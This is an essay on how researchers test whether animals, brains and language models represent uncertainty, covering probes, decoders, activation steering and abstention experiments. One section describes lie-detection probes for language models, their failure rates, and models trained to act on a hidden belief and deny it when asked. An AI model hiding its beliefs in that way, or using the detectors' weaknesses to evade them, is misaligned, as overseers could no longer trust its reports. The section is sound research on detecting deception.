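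Apes search for food selectively, rather than just looking around until they see it. Subias and colleagues report that some apes looked into tubes less often if they had heard the food rattle when someone shook the tube that held it. When looking took more effort, apes looked less if they had seen where the food went but kept looking if they hadn't. Capuchin monkeys looked less in both cases.

The animal has to learn something from watching before anyone can test whether it knows what it has learned. Eaton and colleagues gave a similar test to an arctic fox, which chose no more accurately when it had seen someone hide the food than when it hadn't. It also looked no more often when it hadn't seen the food being hidden, but we can conclude little from this because the fox didn't seem to use what it had seen.

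### Being unsure and knowing that one is

Subias and colleagues conclude that researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. But philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what this monitoring involves.

Peter Carruthers defends a *first-order* account, in which an animal's decision depends on its beliefs about the world and not on beliefs about its own beliefs. Suppose a monkey weakly believes that a box is dense, and the two responses look about equally risky. It might decline the trial without representing that its belief is weak. Or it might feel anxious and choose whatever relieves the anxiety. Josef Perner similarly argues that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal is merely uncertain or also knows that it is uncertain.

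These serious objections to metacognition don't necessarily apply to the process claim, which doesn't require a system to know that it is unsure. Even if Carruthers is right, a monkey whose weak belief leads it to decline could have a state that represents its uncertainty. The table of payoffs is the more serious rival explanation, because an animal could use one without representing how probable each answer is.

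People may also fail a test that rules out the use of public cues. Beran and Friedlein note in *Monkey Judgments of Memory* that the font of a text affects how well people expect to remember it, even when it makes no difference to what they recall. Rhesus monkeys similarly bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, although they remembered those pictures no better. Their bets therefore depended partly on something other than the strength of the memory. But someone who falsely believed that clear pictures are easier to remember would bet in the same way, so the mistake doesn't show that monkeys have no representation of doubt.

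In experiments that Subias and colleagues review, capuchins learned to use a response for boxes of intermediate density but hardly ever used an uncertain response on hard trials. This suggests that macaques, which do use the uncertain response, are not just using it as a label for a middle category. However, capuchins declined more trials when the rewards changed, so they may just be more willing to gamble than macaques.

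### A barrier only some animals have seen through

The same problem arises when researchers ask whether animals attribute beliefs to others. A chimpanzee that avoids food a dominant rival watched someone hide might think that the rival knows where the food is, or it might have a rule that rivals go for food they were facing when someone hid it. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in the early 2000s that tests of this kind can't distinguish the two. The chimpanzee has to work out what the rival knows from something observable, such as which way the rival was facing, and a rule that goes straight from that observation to a prediction would do just as well. The look-up player likewise goes straight from the cue to a response, with no posterior in between.

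Cecilia Heyes had proposed a way round this in 1998. A chimpanzee wears two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that differ only in colour when seen from the outside. Someone else then wears them. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone behave differently in the two pairs, so it can't have learned a rule about that and has to apply what it learned from wearing them itself.

Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011) used this idea with 18-month-old infants. Some infants tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on one that looked the same but was see-through. All the infants then watched a woman put on a similar blindfold while a puppet removed a toy from where she had last seen it. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where she would wrongly expect to find the toy. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in great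 apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance but that some of the apes had seen through close up.

As with the coloured cues in Sato and Kording's experiment, subjects don't know what the barrier means until the experimenters teach them, so they can't work out the answer from a lifetime of watching others. The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on where subjects look in anticipation, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating several anticipatory-looking results with young children.

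Even a reliable result would have another possible explanation. An ape might have a rule that people search for an object where it was when they last had a clear line of sight to it. The ape would know from its own experience whether the barrier blocks that line, and it could apply the rule without attributing a belief to anyone.

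## Decoding uncertainty from brains and language models

If a system tracks its uncertainty, as the combiner does, a neuroscientist or an engineer may be able to read that uncertainty from the system's internal activity. They would normally use a *decoder*, a formula that estimates a quantity from measurements of that activity. A simple decoder for a network's activity is usually called a *probe*.

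### Training and testing a decoder

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain the method with an imaginary experiment. A person in a brain scanner looks at striped patterns, each tilted one of two ways. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures the activity in each. If the researchers select 100 voxels, each trial gives them 100 numbers, which they can treat as a point in 100-dimensional space. A program then looks for a flat boundary that separates the points for one tilt from the points for the other.

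The program uses only some of the trials to find the boundary. The researchers then use the boundary to guess the tilt on the remaining trials, and repeat the procedure with different trials held back. If the guesses are reliably right more than half the time, the activity contains information about the tilt. Holding trials back is essential because, with 100 voxels and 100 trials, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

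Probing a language model works in much the same way. The model breaks text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe gives each of these numbers, h, a weight, w, and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

Training adjusts the probe's weights and the constant c until the estimates are close to the correct values for one set of texts. The researchers then test the probe on other texts. The language model doesn't change.

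### Information that the system may not use

A decoder can succeed even when the system has no state that stands for the decoded quantity. The look-up player, for example, has only a signal b for the kind of cue on the screen, which is 0 for the sharp cue and 1 for the blurred one. The ideal posterior SD is about 0.89 cm after the sharp cue and 1.41 cm after the blurred one, so a probe can calculate it as 0.89 + 0.52b. The probe will be right on every new trial, although the player keeps no record of how unsure he should be.

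Ritchie and colleagues argue that it is generally unsafe to infer that the brain represents something because we can decode it, since researchers rarely know what information a decoder relies on. For example, decoders can read the tilt of stripes from scans of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what we see. Neurons there sit in columns that each respond most to a certain tilt. But the columns are about as wide as a voxel, the smallest unit of the scan, or narrower, so it is unclear how the scans reveal the tilt. The decoder may depend on activity caused by the edges of the picture, or on how responses vary across the field of view.

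Decoding accuracy can also be a poor guide to what a brain area does. Decoders read the direction of motion more reliably from V1 than from MT+, even though most MT+ neurons signal direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion.

A powerful decoder may compute an answer that isn't represented in the brain activity it decodes. In *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, Morrison (2023) imagines showing someone "2+2". A decoder could predict from activity in the visual cortex that the person will say "4", even if the visual cortex represents only the shapes of the symbols.

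A probe of a language model may also memorise answers, a related problem that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check for in 2019. Suppose a probe identifies whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researchers give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels would be no use to the network, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 85% on the real task and 40% on the control is better evidence that the network distinguishes nouns from verbs than one that scores 95% and 90%.

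In the hidden-target game, a control task could replace the posterior SD with a random number for each kind of cue. With only two cues, a probe could fit any two numbers perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero whether it was applied to the combiner or the look-up player. With ten kinds of cue and ten amounts of scatter, the 100 random numbers would be much harder to fit with a simple probe. High selectivity would then suggest that the information is available in a simple form, but the system still might not use it.

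### Four criteria for a representation of uncertainty

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for judging whether brain activity represents uncertainty. Brain activity can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Activity that represents uncertainty must at least show *sensitivity*, meaning that it changes when uncertainty does. In a study by Vilares and colleagues, people in a scanner saw clouds of dots and estimated the position the dots were scattered around. Activity in early visual areas was higher when the dots were more spread out. But a more spread-out cloud also looks different, so the activity might have reflected the image rather than the person's uncertainty.

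To rule this out, researchers test for *specificity* by holding another possible explanation fixed and checking whether the activity still follows uncertainty. Dekleva and colleagues gave monkeys two sources of information about which way to reach, the cue on the current trial and the history of earlier cues. The activity still followed the monkeys' likely uncertainty when either source stayed the same.

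A state that represents uncertainty should also show *invariance*, meaning that it stays the same when something irrelevant changes and the uncertainty doesn't. Michael and colleagues asked people to sort objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others, and found a common signal that tracked uncertainty about whichever feature mattered. Lippl and colleagues call for source invariance, which applies the same idea to different causes of uncertainty.

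The last criterion, *functionality*, is that the state affects behaviour. Walker and colleagues accept that this is a causal claim, but most of the studies they review show only that the activity and the behaviour are correlated.

The look-up player's signal for a blurred cue would do well on sensitivity, and it affects where he points. It fails on specificity because it changes only when the kind of cue changes. It also fails on invariance, because it would be absent after a sharp cue shown too briefly to see well, even if he were just as likely to miss. So showing that a signal follows uncertainty and affects behaviour doesn't show that it represents uncertainty.

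### Reading uncertainty on a single trial

Many studies compare average activity in easy and hard conditions. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* (Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2021) shows how this comparison can mislead. The paper models how barn owls locate a sound from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In a model, researchers can calculate how uncertain an ideal listener would be on every trial.

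When Dehaene and colleagues added more noise to the sounds, some features of the simulated neurons, such as the range of time differences to which each neuron responded, changed along with the average uncertainty. But none of these features gave an accurate estimate of the uncertainty on individual trials. Even at a fixed noise level, this uncertainty varies because the sounds at the two ears happen to match better on some trials than on others. Estimating it required the activity of the whole population of simulated neurons. A feature can therefore follow the average closely and still be a poor guide to what an animal should believe at a given moment, though the result doesn't show how real owls represent uncertainty.

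Researchers can decode uncertainty from a single trial by taking a model of how neurons respond to each stimulus and using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each stimulus given the response. Suppose vertical and tilted stripes are equally common, and a neuron's spike count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two for vertical stripes and eight for tilted ones. If the neuron fires twice, the probability of that count is 0.27 for vertical stripes and 0.011 for tilted ones, so the probability that the stripes are vertical is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.011), or about 96%. If it fires four times, the probabilities are 0.090 and 0.057, and the probability that the stripes are vertical is only about 61%.

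The same picture can make this neuron fire twice on one trial and four times on the next. The decoded uncertainty therefore changes between trials of the same picture, and researchers can check whether the subject's behaviour changes with it. This is a good test of specificity and functionality together, because the picture can't explain the changes.

### Contrast and choice in monkeys

Edgar Walker led an experiment of this kind, published in 2020, which Morrison describes in detail. Two monkeys saw striped patterns from two categories over about 300,000 trials. The stripes in one category were usually within 5 degrees of a certain angle, while the tilts in the other varied much more. The monkeys indicated the category by looking at a blue or a red dot.

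The best choice depends on how precisely a monkey sees the tilt. Suppose the tilts in the two categories have SDs of 3 and 15 degrees, and the monkey's error has an SD of e. What it sees then has a variance of A = 9 + e² for the narrow category and B = 225 + e² for the wide one. It should choose the narrow category whenever the tilt seems smaller than k, where

k² = AB / (B − A) × ln(B / A)

k is about 6.3 degrees when e is 2 degrees, and about 8.9 degrees when e is 5 degrees. A monkey that sees a tilt of 7 degrees should therefore choose the wide category when its vision is precise and the narrow category when it isn't.

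When the researchers reduced the contrast to make the tilt harder to see, the monkeys moved their limits outward, as they should. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 96 neurons in V1 and used an artificial network to estimate how probable each trial's activity was for each possible tilt. These estimates predicted around 80% of the monkeys' choices at low contrast and 90% at high contrast, and did better than a decoder that assumed the uncertainty never changed. They also predicted choices across trials with exactly the same picture, so the network had not just decoded the picture's contrast.

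Morrison objects that the monkey's *estimate* of the contrast can vary even when the actual contrast doesn't. A pattern with 10% contrast might register as 8% on one trial and 12% on another. The decoder may have found this estimate, and the monkey may have learned directly which choice goes with each combination of apparent tilt and apparent contrast. This would be a look-up policy with many more entries than the one in the hidden-target game.

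Morrison suggests making the tilt harder to see in several ways, such as changing the pattern's size, distance or time on the screen. If a state predicts the monkey's choices whatever makes the monkey uncertain, it couldn't just be an estimate of contrast. So answering the objection again requires testing for invariance. Holding the picture fixed rules out explanations that depend on what is on the screen, but not those that depend on how the brain registers it. Attention is another such explanation, because a monkey that pays more attention might have sharper neural responses and also choose differently.

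Morrison also describes a 2011 experiment by Fetsch and colleagues that is less open to the objection about contrast. Monkeys sat on a moving platform in front of a screen of moving dots, and could use both their sense of balance and the dots to judge whether they had moved slightly left or right. When more of the dots moved at random, the monkeys relied less on them, and neurons in an area near the visual cortex seemed to have already weighted the two senses. But a system, like the look-up player, can weight two sources suitably without using probability. Fetsch and colleagues also recorded from one neuron at a time and combined the recordings afterwards, so they couldn't read the state of the whole population on a single trial.

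Morrison's other concerns about the 2020 experiment matter less for the process claim. He mainly asks whether conscious experience includes degrees of confidence, so he wants to find a posterior, and he points out that the monkeys' decoder found a likelihood. But a brain that tracks the likelihood and combines it with a prior would still be using probabilities in its choices. He also worries slightly that the decoder, with two hidden layers of 400 to 1,000 units each, could do some of the inference itself. He thinks that the brain, with its billions of neurons, could easily do as much, but that a simpler decoder would be better evidence.

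### Decoded uncertainty and human confidence

Geurts and colleagues looked for a link between brain activity and the confidence people report. Walker and colleagues use this study as a main example of decoding based on an explicit model of neural activity. Thirty-two people in a scanner saw a low-contrast striped pattern for 1.5 seconds. After a pause, they rotated a bar to match the pattern's angle, then rated their confidence on a continuous scale.

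The decoder used a model in which each voxel has an average response to each angle, with random variation around it. The researchers inverted this model to get a probability distribution over angles on every trial, and used its standard deviation as the decoded uncertainty. The correlation between the decoded and real angles was 0.60. People tended to be more confident when the decoded distribution was narrower.

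People's answers also varied more when the decoded uncertainty was high, but the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers accounted for some angles being easier to judge than others. It may be weak partly because of the limits of the scanner, since each voxel combines the activity of at least 10,000 neurons. Results like these can support the claim that the visual cortex contains some information about uncertainty, but they are too weak to determine how sure a particular person was on a particular trial.

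The researchers checked several simpler explanations for the differences in confidence. People's confidence did not depend on their blinks, eye movements or overall level of activity in the visual cortex. Overall activity tends to rise with attention, so the last result makes it less likely that people were just reporting how closely they had been looking.

These studies mostly used random changes in the brain's response to similar pictures. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* (Dai, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to uncertainty caused by the picture's contrast. If the same decoded quantity predicted behaviour for both sources of uncertainty, that would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

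### Uncertainty about one thing or about everything

Finding that the visual cortex represents uncertainty doesn't show how widely the brain does so. Koblinger and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The brain might represent uncertainty *opportunistically*, only for the quantity that matters to the current decision, or *constitutively*, throughout perception, including for things irrelevant to the decision.

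In their example of looking for a bicycle at a crowded station, an opportunistic brain would represent uncertainty only about where the bicycle is. A constitutive one would also represent how far it can trust colours in the dark, how ambiguous the shape of a half-hidden bicycle is, and how precisely the person remembers the station's layout. The extra information would make new tasks easier, such as describing the bicycle's colour to a passer-by, but representing it would take far more computation. A full posterior over three features with ten possible values each has 1,000 entries, and one over ten such features has 10 billion.

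In 2021 Koblinger and colleagues thought that the behavioural evidence for constitutive representation was insufficient. The two experiments on stripes don't settle the question, because in both the tilt was what the subject had to judge. In a better test, a monkey would judge the tilt while researchers decoded its uncertainty about something it could ignore, such as the spacing of the stripes. The researchers would then reward the monkey for using that information, without retraining it.

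The choice of method can also affect where researchers find uncertainty. Walker and colleagues point out that decoding a stimulus together with its uncertainty works best in early sensory areas, where scientists know how neurons respond. Researchers who search the whole brain for anything that varies with uncertainty often find it in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, closer to where the brain makes decisions. Both findings could be right if later areas extract a summary of the uncertainty from the sensory areas and use it for decisions.

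### A language model trained to update like a Bayesian

Researchers can record every number inside a language model, so they avoid the problem of coarse brain scans. They can more easily test whether those numbers encode the right beliefs if they use a task for which they can calculate those beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends flights to a customer whose preferences it isn't given.

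In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then finds out which one the customer prefers. The customer gives each feature a hidden weight, which can take one of five values, so there are at most 625 sets of preferences. An ideal assistant starts with a prior over these sets, updates it by Bayes' rule after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the customer.

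The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, an open language model. One had extra training to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong, and the other to predict the customer's actual choice. On new customers, the first version gave the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model did little better than chance (one in three).

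Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the prior and posterior over the customer's preferences. They measured the difference between the decoded and ideal beliefs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. They also looked for the size of the change in belief from one round to the next, instead of the likelihood.

| What the probe looked for | Trained to copy the ideal assistant | Trained on the customer's choices |
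|---|---|---|
| Prior (difference from the ideal, lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior (difference from the ideal, lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Change in belief (correlation with the ideal, higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Probes could decode all three in the middle layers of both trained versions but not in the original model. The original model had processed the same conversations, so the customer's preferences can't be decoded from just any network that has read the text. The extra training for both versions consisted only of recommendations or choices, with no probability distributions over preferences.

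These results didn't show that the models used the decoded beliefs, and a model's recommendations were no closer to the ideal in conversations where its decoded beliefs were more accurate. The researchers therefore changed the internal states directly. They found that the version trained on the ideal assistant partly relied on the beliefs, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.52 for the other version, where chance is about 0.5. Changing the belief in the later layers had no such effect, although a probe could still read it there.

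They also used the ideal assistant's formula to calculate the best recommendation from the decoded beliefs. For the version trained on the ideal assistant, this gave the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the other version, it did so 78% of the time, compared with 69%. The second version seems to have held information about the customer that it failed to turn into good recommendations, so judging its beliefs from its recommendations alone would underestimate what it had learned.

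### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

The flight task is much simpler than ordinary language, where nobody knows all the hidden facts that a good predictor should track. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text that otherwise reads fairly naturally.

Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents while slightly shifting the model's internal activity in one of eight directions. The direction in use was the hidden state. At each token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. When it changed, it moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller network from scratch on this text, with no information about the hidden states.

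An ideal observer who knows the rules can calculate the correct belief about the state after every token. Suppose she is certain that the last state was 3. Before seeing the next token, she gives state 3 a probability of 0.95 and states 2 and 4 a probability of 0.025 each. The token she then sees has a probability of 0.02 in state 4 and 0.01 in the other two. She multiplies these by her prior probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.93 for state 3, 0.05 for state 4 and 0.02 for state 2.

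Jerpelea trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the small network's activity. At the best layer, the probe had an R² of 0.49, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. The state with the highest predicted probability was the true one 57.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even the ideal observer was right only 76.2% of the time, because the text often leaves the state unclear.

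Two control networks help explain this result. One learned from text that Jerpelea had not shifted. Its activity contained little information about the ideal beliefs, although a probe could still identify the state better than chance, because ordinary text contains traces of the same eight directions. The other learned from text with the same eight states, but the state could jump to any of the other seven. On the original text, a probe of this second network had an R² of 0.41 and identified the right state 52% of the time.

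Most of what the probe decoded therefore didn't depend on knowing about the ring. A network that only recognised the style of the last few tokens might do quite well. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the main network having learned how the states follow one another. In support of this, the difference disappeared before the first change of state in each document, where knowing their order wouldn't help.

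The network also seems to have arranged the states in the right order. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each state, using only the text before the first change so that traces of an earlier state couldn't produce a circle by themselves. The true order fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Neither control network showed this pattern. The study is good evidence that a network can learn a hidden variable and its dynamics from fairly natural text, but it covers only one kind of hidden variable and doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe found.

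### Truth, lies and the problem of checking

Researchers often have no ideal observer to compare an ordinary language model with, so early work looked for something simpler than a degree of belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that such probes could fail on simple negations. A probe that works on "Paris is the capital of France" but fails on "Paris is not the capital of France" may have learned to recognise something that often goes with truth, such as a resemblance to familiar facts. This failure was part of the background to the conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed.

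Later probes aimed to catch models saying things they didn't believe. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens when it should have used the average score of each answer. With this corrected, the probe caught 73% of deceptive answers.

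Cooney and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. To test a lie detector, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes. They often train models to hide something and treat the models' denials as lies, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, without any belief about the sky's colour.

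They group the evidence that a model believes something into three kinds:

- *Behavioural evidence* is what the model says or does, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. It is stronger if the belief shows up in many different contexts, and weaker if the researcher's prompt could have suggested the belief.
- *Internal evidence* comes from the model's activity. It could reveal a belief that the model never expresses, but current methods often fail to give reliable results.
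- *Instillation evidence* is about how the model would have acquired the belief, for example from its instructions or from widely known facts in its training data. It is less convincing for implausible claims, which a model may not accept even if someone tells it to.

Cooney and colleagues don't think any of these is sufficient by itself. There is also a circularity, because establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can test detectors only on lies they can recognise some other way, and those may be easier to detect than the rest.

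Their own approach was to train 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly, it says that it has no information about the user's gender. On new tasks that depended on gender indirectly, the models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% or 78% of the time, depending on the underlying model. This is like a transfer test, since the belief has to affect tasks that the model wasn't trained on.

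Cooney and colleagues then tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on how a model answers unrelated questions. They also used another language model as a judge, giving it both the reasoning and the answer. The table gives the *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
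|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues used only cases where the belief was visible in the written reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage. A poorly placed threshold explains part of the drop for the probes. The first probe's scores ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, which is better than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests. Even so, a detector that needs a new threshold for each kind of lie would be hard to rely on when the kind isn't known in advance.

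Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors were better at identifying lies that models were told to tell when the models were more capable. This may mean that information about honesty becomes easier to read as models improve. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, and that they may be more useful as one source of evidence among several.

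## Changing the internal state and watching behaviour

Decoding can't show whether a system uses an internal state, so researchers also change the state and watch the system's behaviour. If the state is a belief, changing only that state should affect behaviour as a change of belief would, without affecting anything that doesn't depend on that belief.

In the hidden-target game, this gives exact predictions. Suppose an investigator finds the combiner's record of how widely the targets scatter and changes the recorded variance from 4 to 12. This single change should raise the combiner's weight from 0.8 to 0.92 for the sharp cue and from 0.5 to 0.75 for the blurred one. The combiner should still know where the usual place is and be able to tell the cues apart. The look-up player has no such record, so raising his number for the sharp cue to 0.92 would leave his number for the blurred cue at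 0.5.

It is much easier to show that disturbing an internal state disturbs a response, but this is weak evidence that the system represents its beliefs. A sore arm would affect both players' pointing, so the effect doesn't distinguish them.

### Confidence and choice in animal brains

Neuroscientists can temporarily switch off part of an animal's brain. Lak and colleagues (2014) did this with rats that smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. The reward for a correct choice came after an unpredictable delay, and a rat could give up at any time and start a new trial.

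A rat that is more confident should wait longer for its reward. Suppose the delays average two seconds and a reward that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive at any moment. After t seconds without a reward, the odds that the rat chose correctly are exp(−t/2) times what they were at the start. If the rat leaves when its chance of being right has dropped to one in three, it should wait about 5.8 seconds when it starts out 90% sure and 2.2 seconds when it starts out 60% sure. Real rats' waiting times depend on their confidence, and *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time is a much better guide to confidence than reaction time.

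When Lak and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting no longer reflected their confidence properly. Choosing and waiting must therefore rely on partly different processes. The orbitofrontal cortex might store the rat's confidence, or it might only convert confidence stored elsewhere into a decision about how long to wait. Inactivating it would have the same effect in either case, so the result doesn't show that confidence is stored there.

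Experiments on monkeys have separated memory from judgments about memory. Subias and colleagues describe work by Miyamoto's group in which temporarily inactivating parts of the frontal cortex made monkeys worse at judging whether they had remembered correctly, but no worse at remembering. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that such judgments did not depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that mattered for the rats' waiting. This doesn't conflict with the rat result, since the species and tasks differ, but it is a reason not to attribute confidence to any one region. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* reviews similar evidence from people, in whom damage to the prefrontal cortex makes reports of confidence less accurate while leaving performance relatively intact.

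Other results reveal more about what the disrupted region contributes. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, and monkeys' bets on their own answers began to depend on how quickly they had responded. Subias and colleagues suggest that the monkeys turned to an external cue because they had lost access to an internal one. Washburn's group used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a monkey's memory instead of its judgment. The monkey still declined tests appropriately, although nothing on the screen could have indicated that its memory was worse.

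A brief electrical current can also change the evidence an animal receives, which is closer to the ideal test. Researchers have stimulated motion-processing areas of monkeys' visual cortex while the monkeys judged which way a noisy pattern of dots was moving, sometimes with the chance to opt out. The stimulation changed both their choices and their willingness to opt out, much as a real change in the dots' motion would have. The same neural signals therefore seem to affect both choice and confidence, though they may represent motion rather than probability.

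### Steering and patching a network

Researchers can intervene much more precisely on an artificial network. While a language model runs, they can change the numbers computed at one layer before later layers use and add to them.

One method is *activation steering*. To steer confidence, researchers record the model's activity on questions where it is confident and on questions where it isn't, always at the same layer and the same point in the text. They subtract the average low-confidence activity from the average high-confidence activity to get a direction, v. Then they give the model a new question, replace its activity h with h + αv, and let it finish. A positive α should make the model more confident, and a negative α should make it less confident.

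In *activation patching*, the new activity comes from another run of the same model. Suppose a network has learned to play the hidden-target game with targets that scatter narrowly (an SD of 1 cm) or widely (2 cm). Researchers show it the blurred cue after a series of widely scattered targets and save its activity. They then show it the same cue after narrowly scattered targets and overwrite part of its activity with the saved version. If that part holds the network's belief about the scatter, the network's weight on the cue should rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Overwriting an entire layer would also copy everything else the layer held, so researchers often patch only a small part, such as the activity along one direction.

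### Confidence and abstention in language models

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether language models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. Their four-phase experiment, inspired by opt-out tasks for animals, used 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

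In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled so that answers given 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time. The other was *verbal confidence*, which they measured in a separate run by showing the model its own answer and asking it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

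The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. The pattern was similar in the other models.

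In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3, whose internal activity they could access. They steered along the direction in that activity between 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so this direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence made it attempt questions it was less likely to get right.

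Steering might have changed the model's confidence or its policy, meaning how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much each contributed. They first measured how far steering shifted probability from the abstain option to the best of the four answers, then how strongly that shift was related to abstention. Multiplying the two effects gives −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The same calculation for changes in policy gives 26%. The effect that remained after allowing for both was −0.32, or 39%, which brings the sum to 132%. They note that the parts need not add up to the total effect when the outcome is yes or no.

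The 67% is also less informative than it sounds. Gemma chose whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained when the abstain option was more probable than the other four. The analysis measures confidence by the change in the difference between the abstain option's probability and the highest probability among the other four. Finding that steering works mainly through this difference is close to finding that steering changes the model's choice by changing the probabilities of the options.

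The steering direction has a similar weakness. The researchers sorted questions into two groups by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in abstaining, and recorded its activity just before it chose. The direction might therefore represent the model's inclination to abstain rather than its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

The fourth phase changed the policy instead. The researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. This resembles a transfer test that changes the cost function, because a high threshold is suitable when mistakes are more harmful. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more often, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would skip. But when its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, and it was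 already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

The models also differed in how they weighed confidence against the threshold. In a model that followed the rule, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold, a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma also almost never abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100. These results support the view that models have a graded measure of confidence they can use under new instructions, though they don't use it as an ideal reasoner would.

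### Confidence in being right, or readiness to commit

Verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after controlling for the probability of the answer, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined this more closely. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only then learned that they could either abstain or commit to the answer, which would go to a user.

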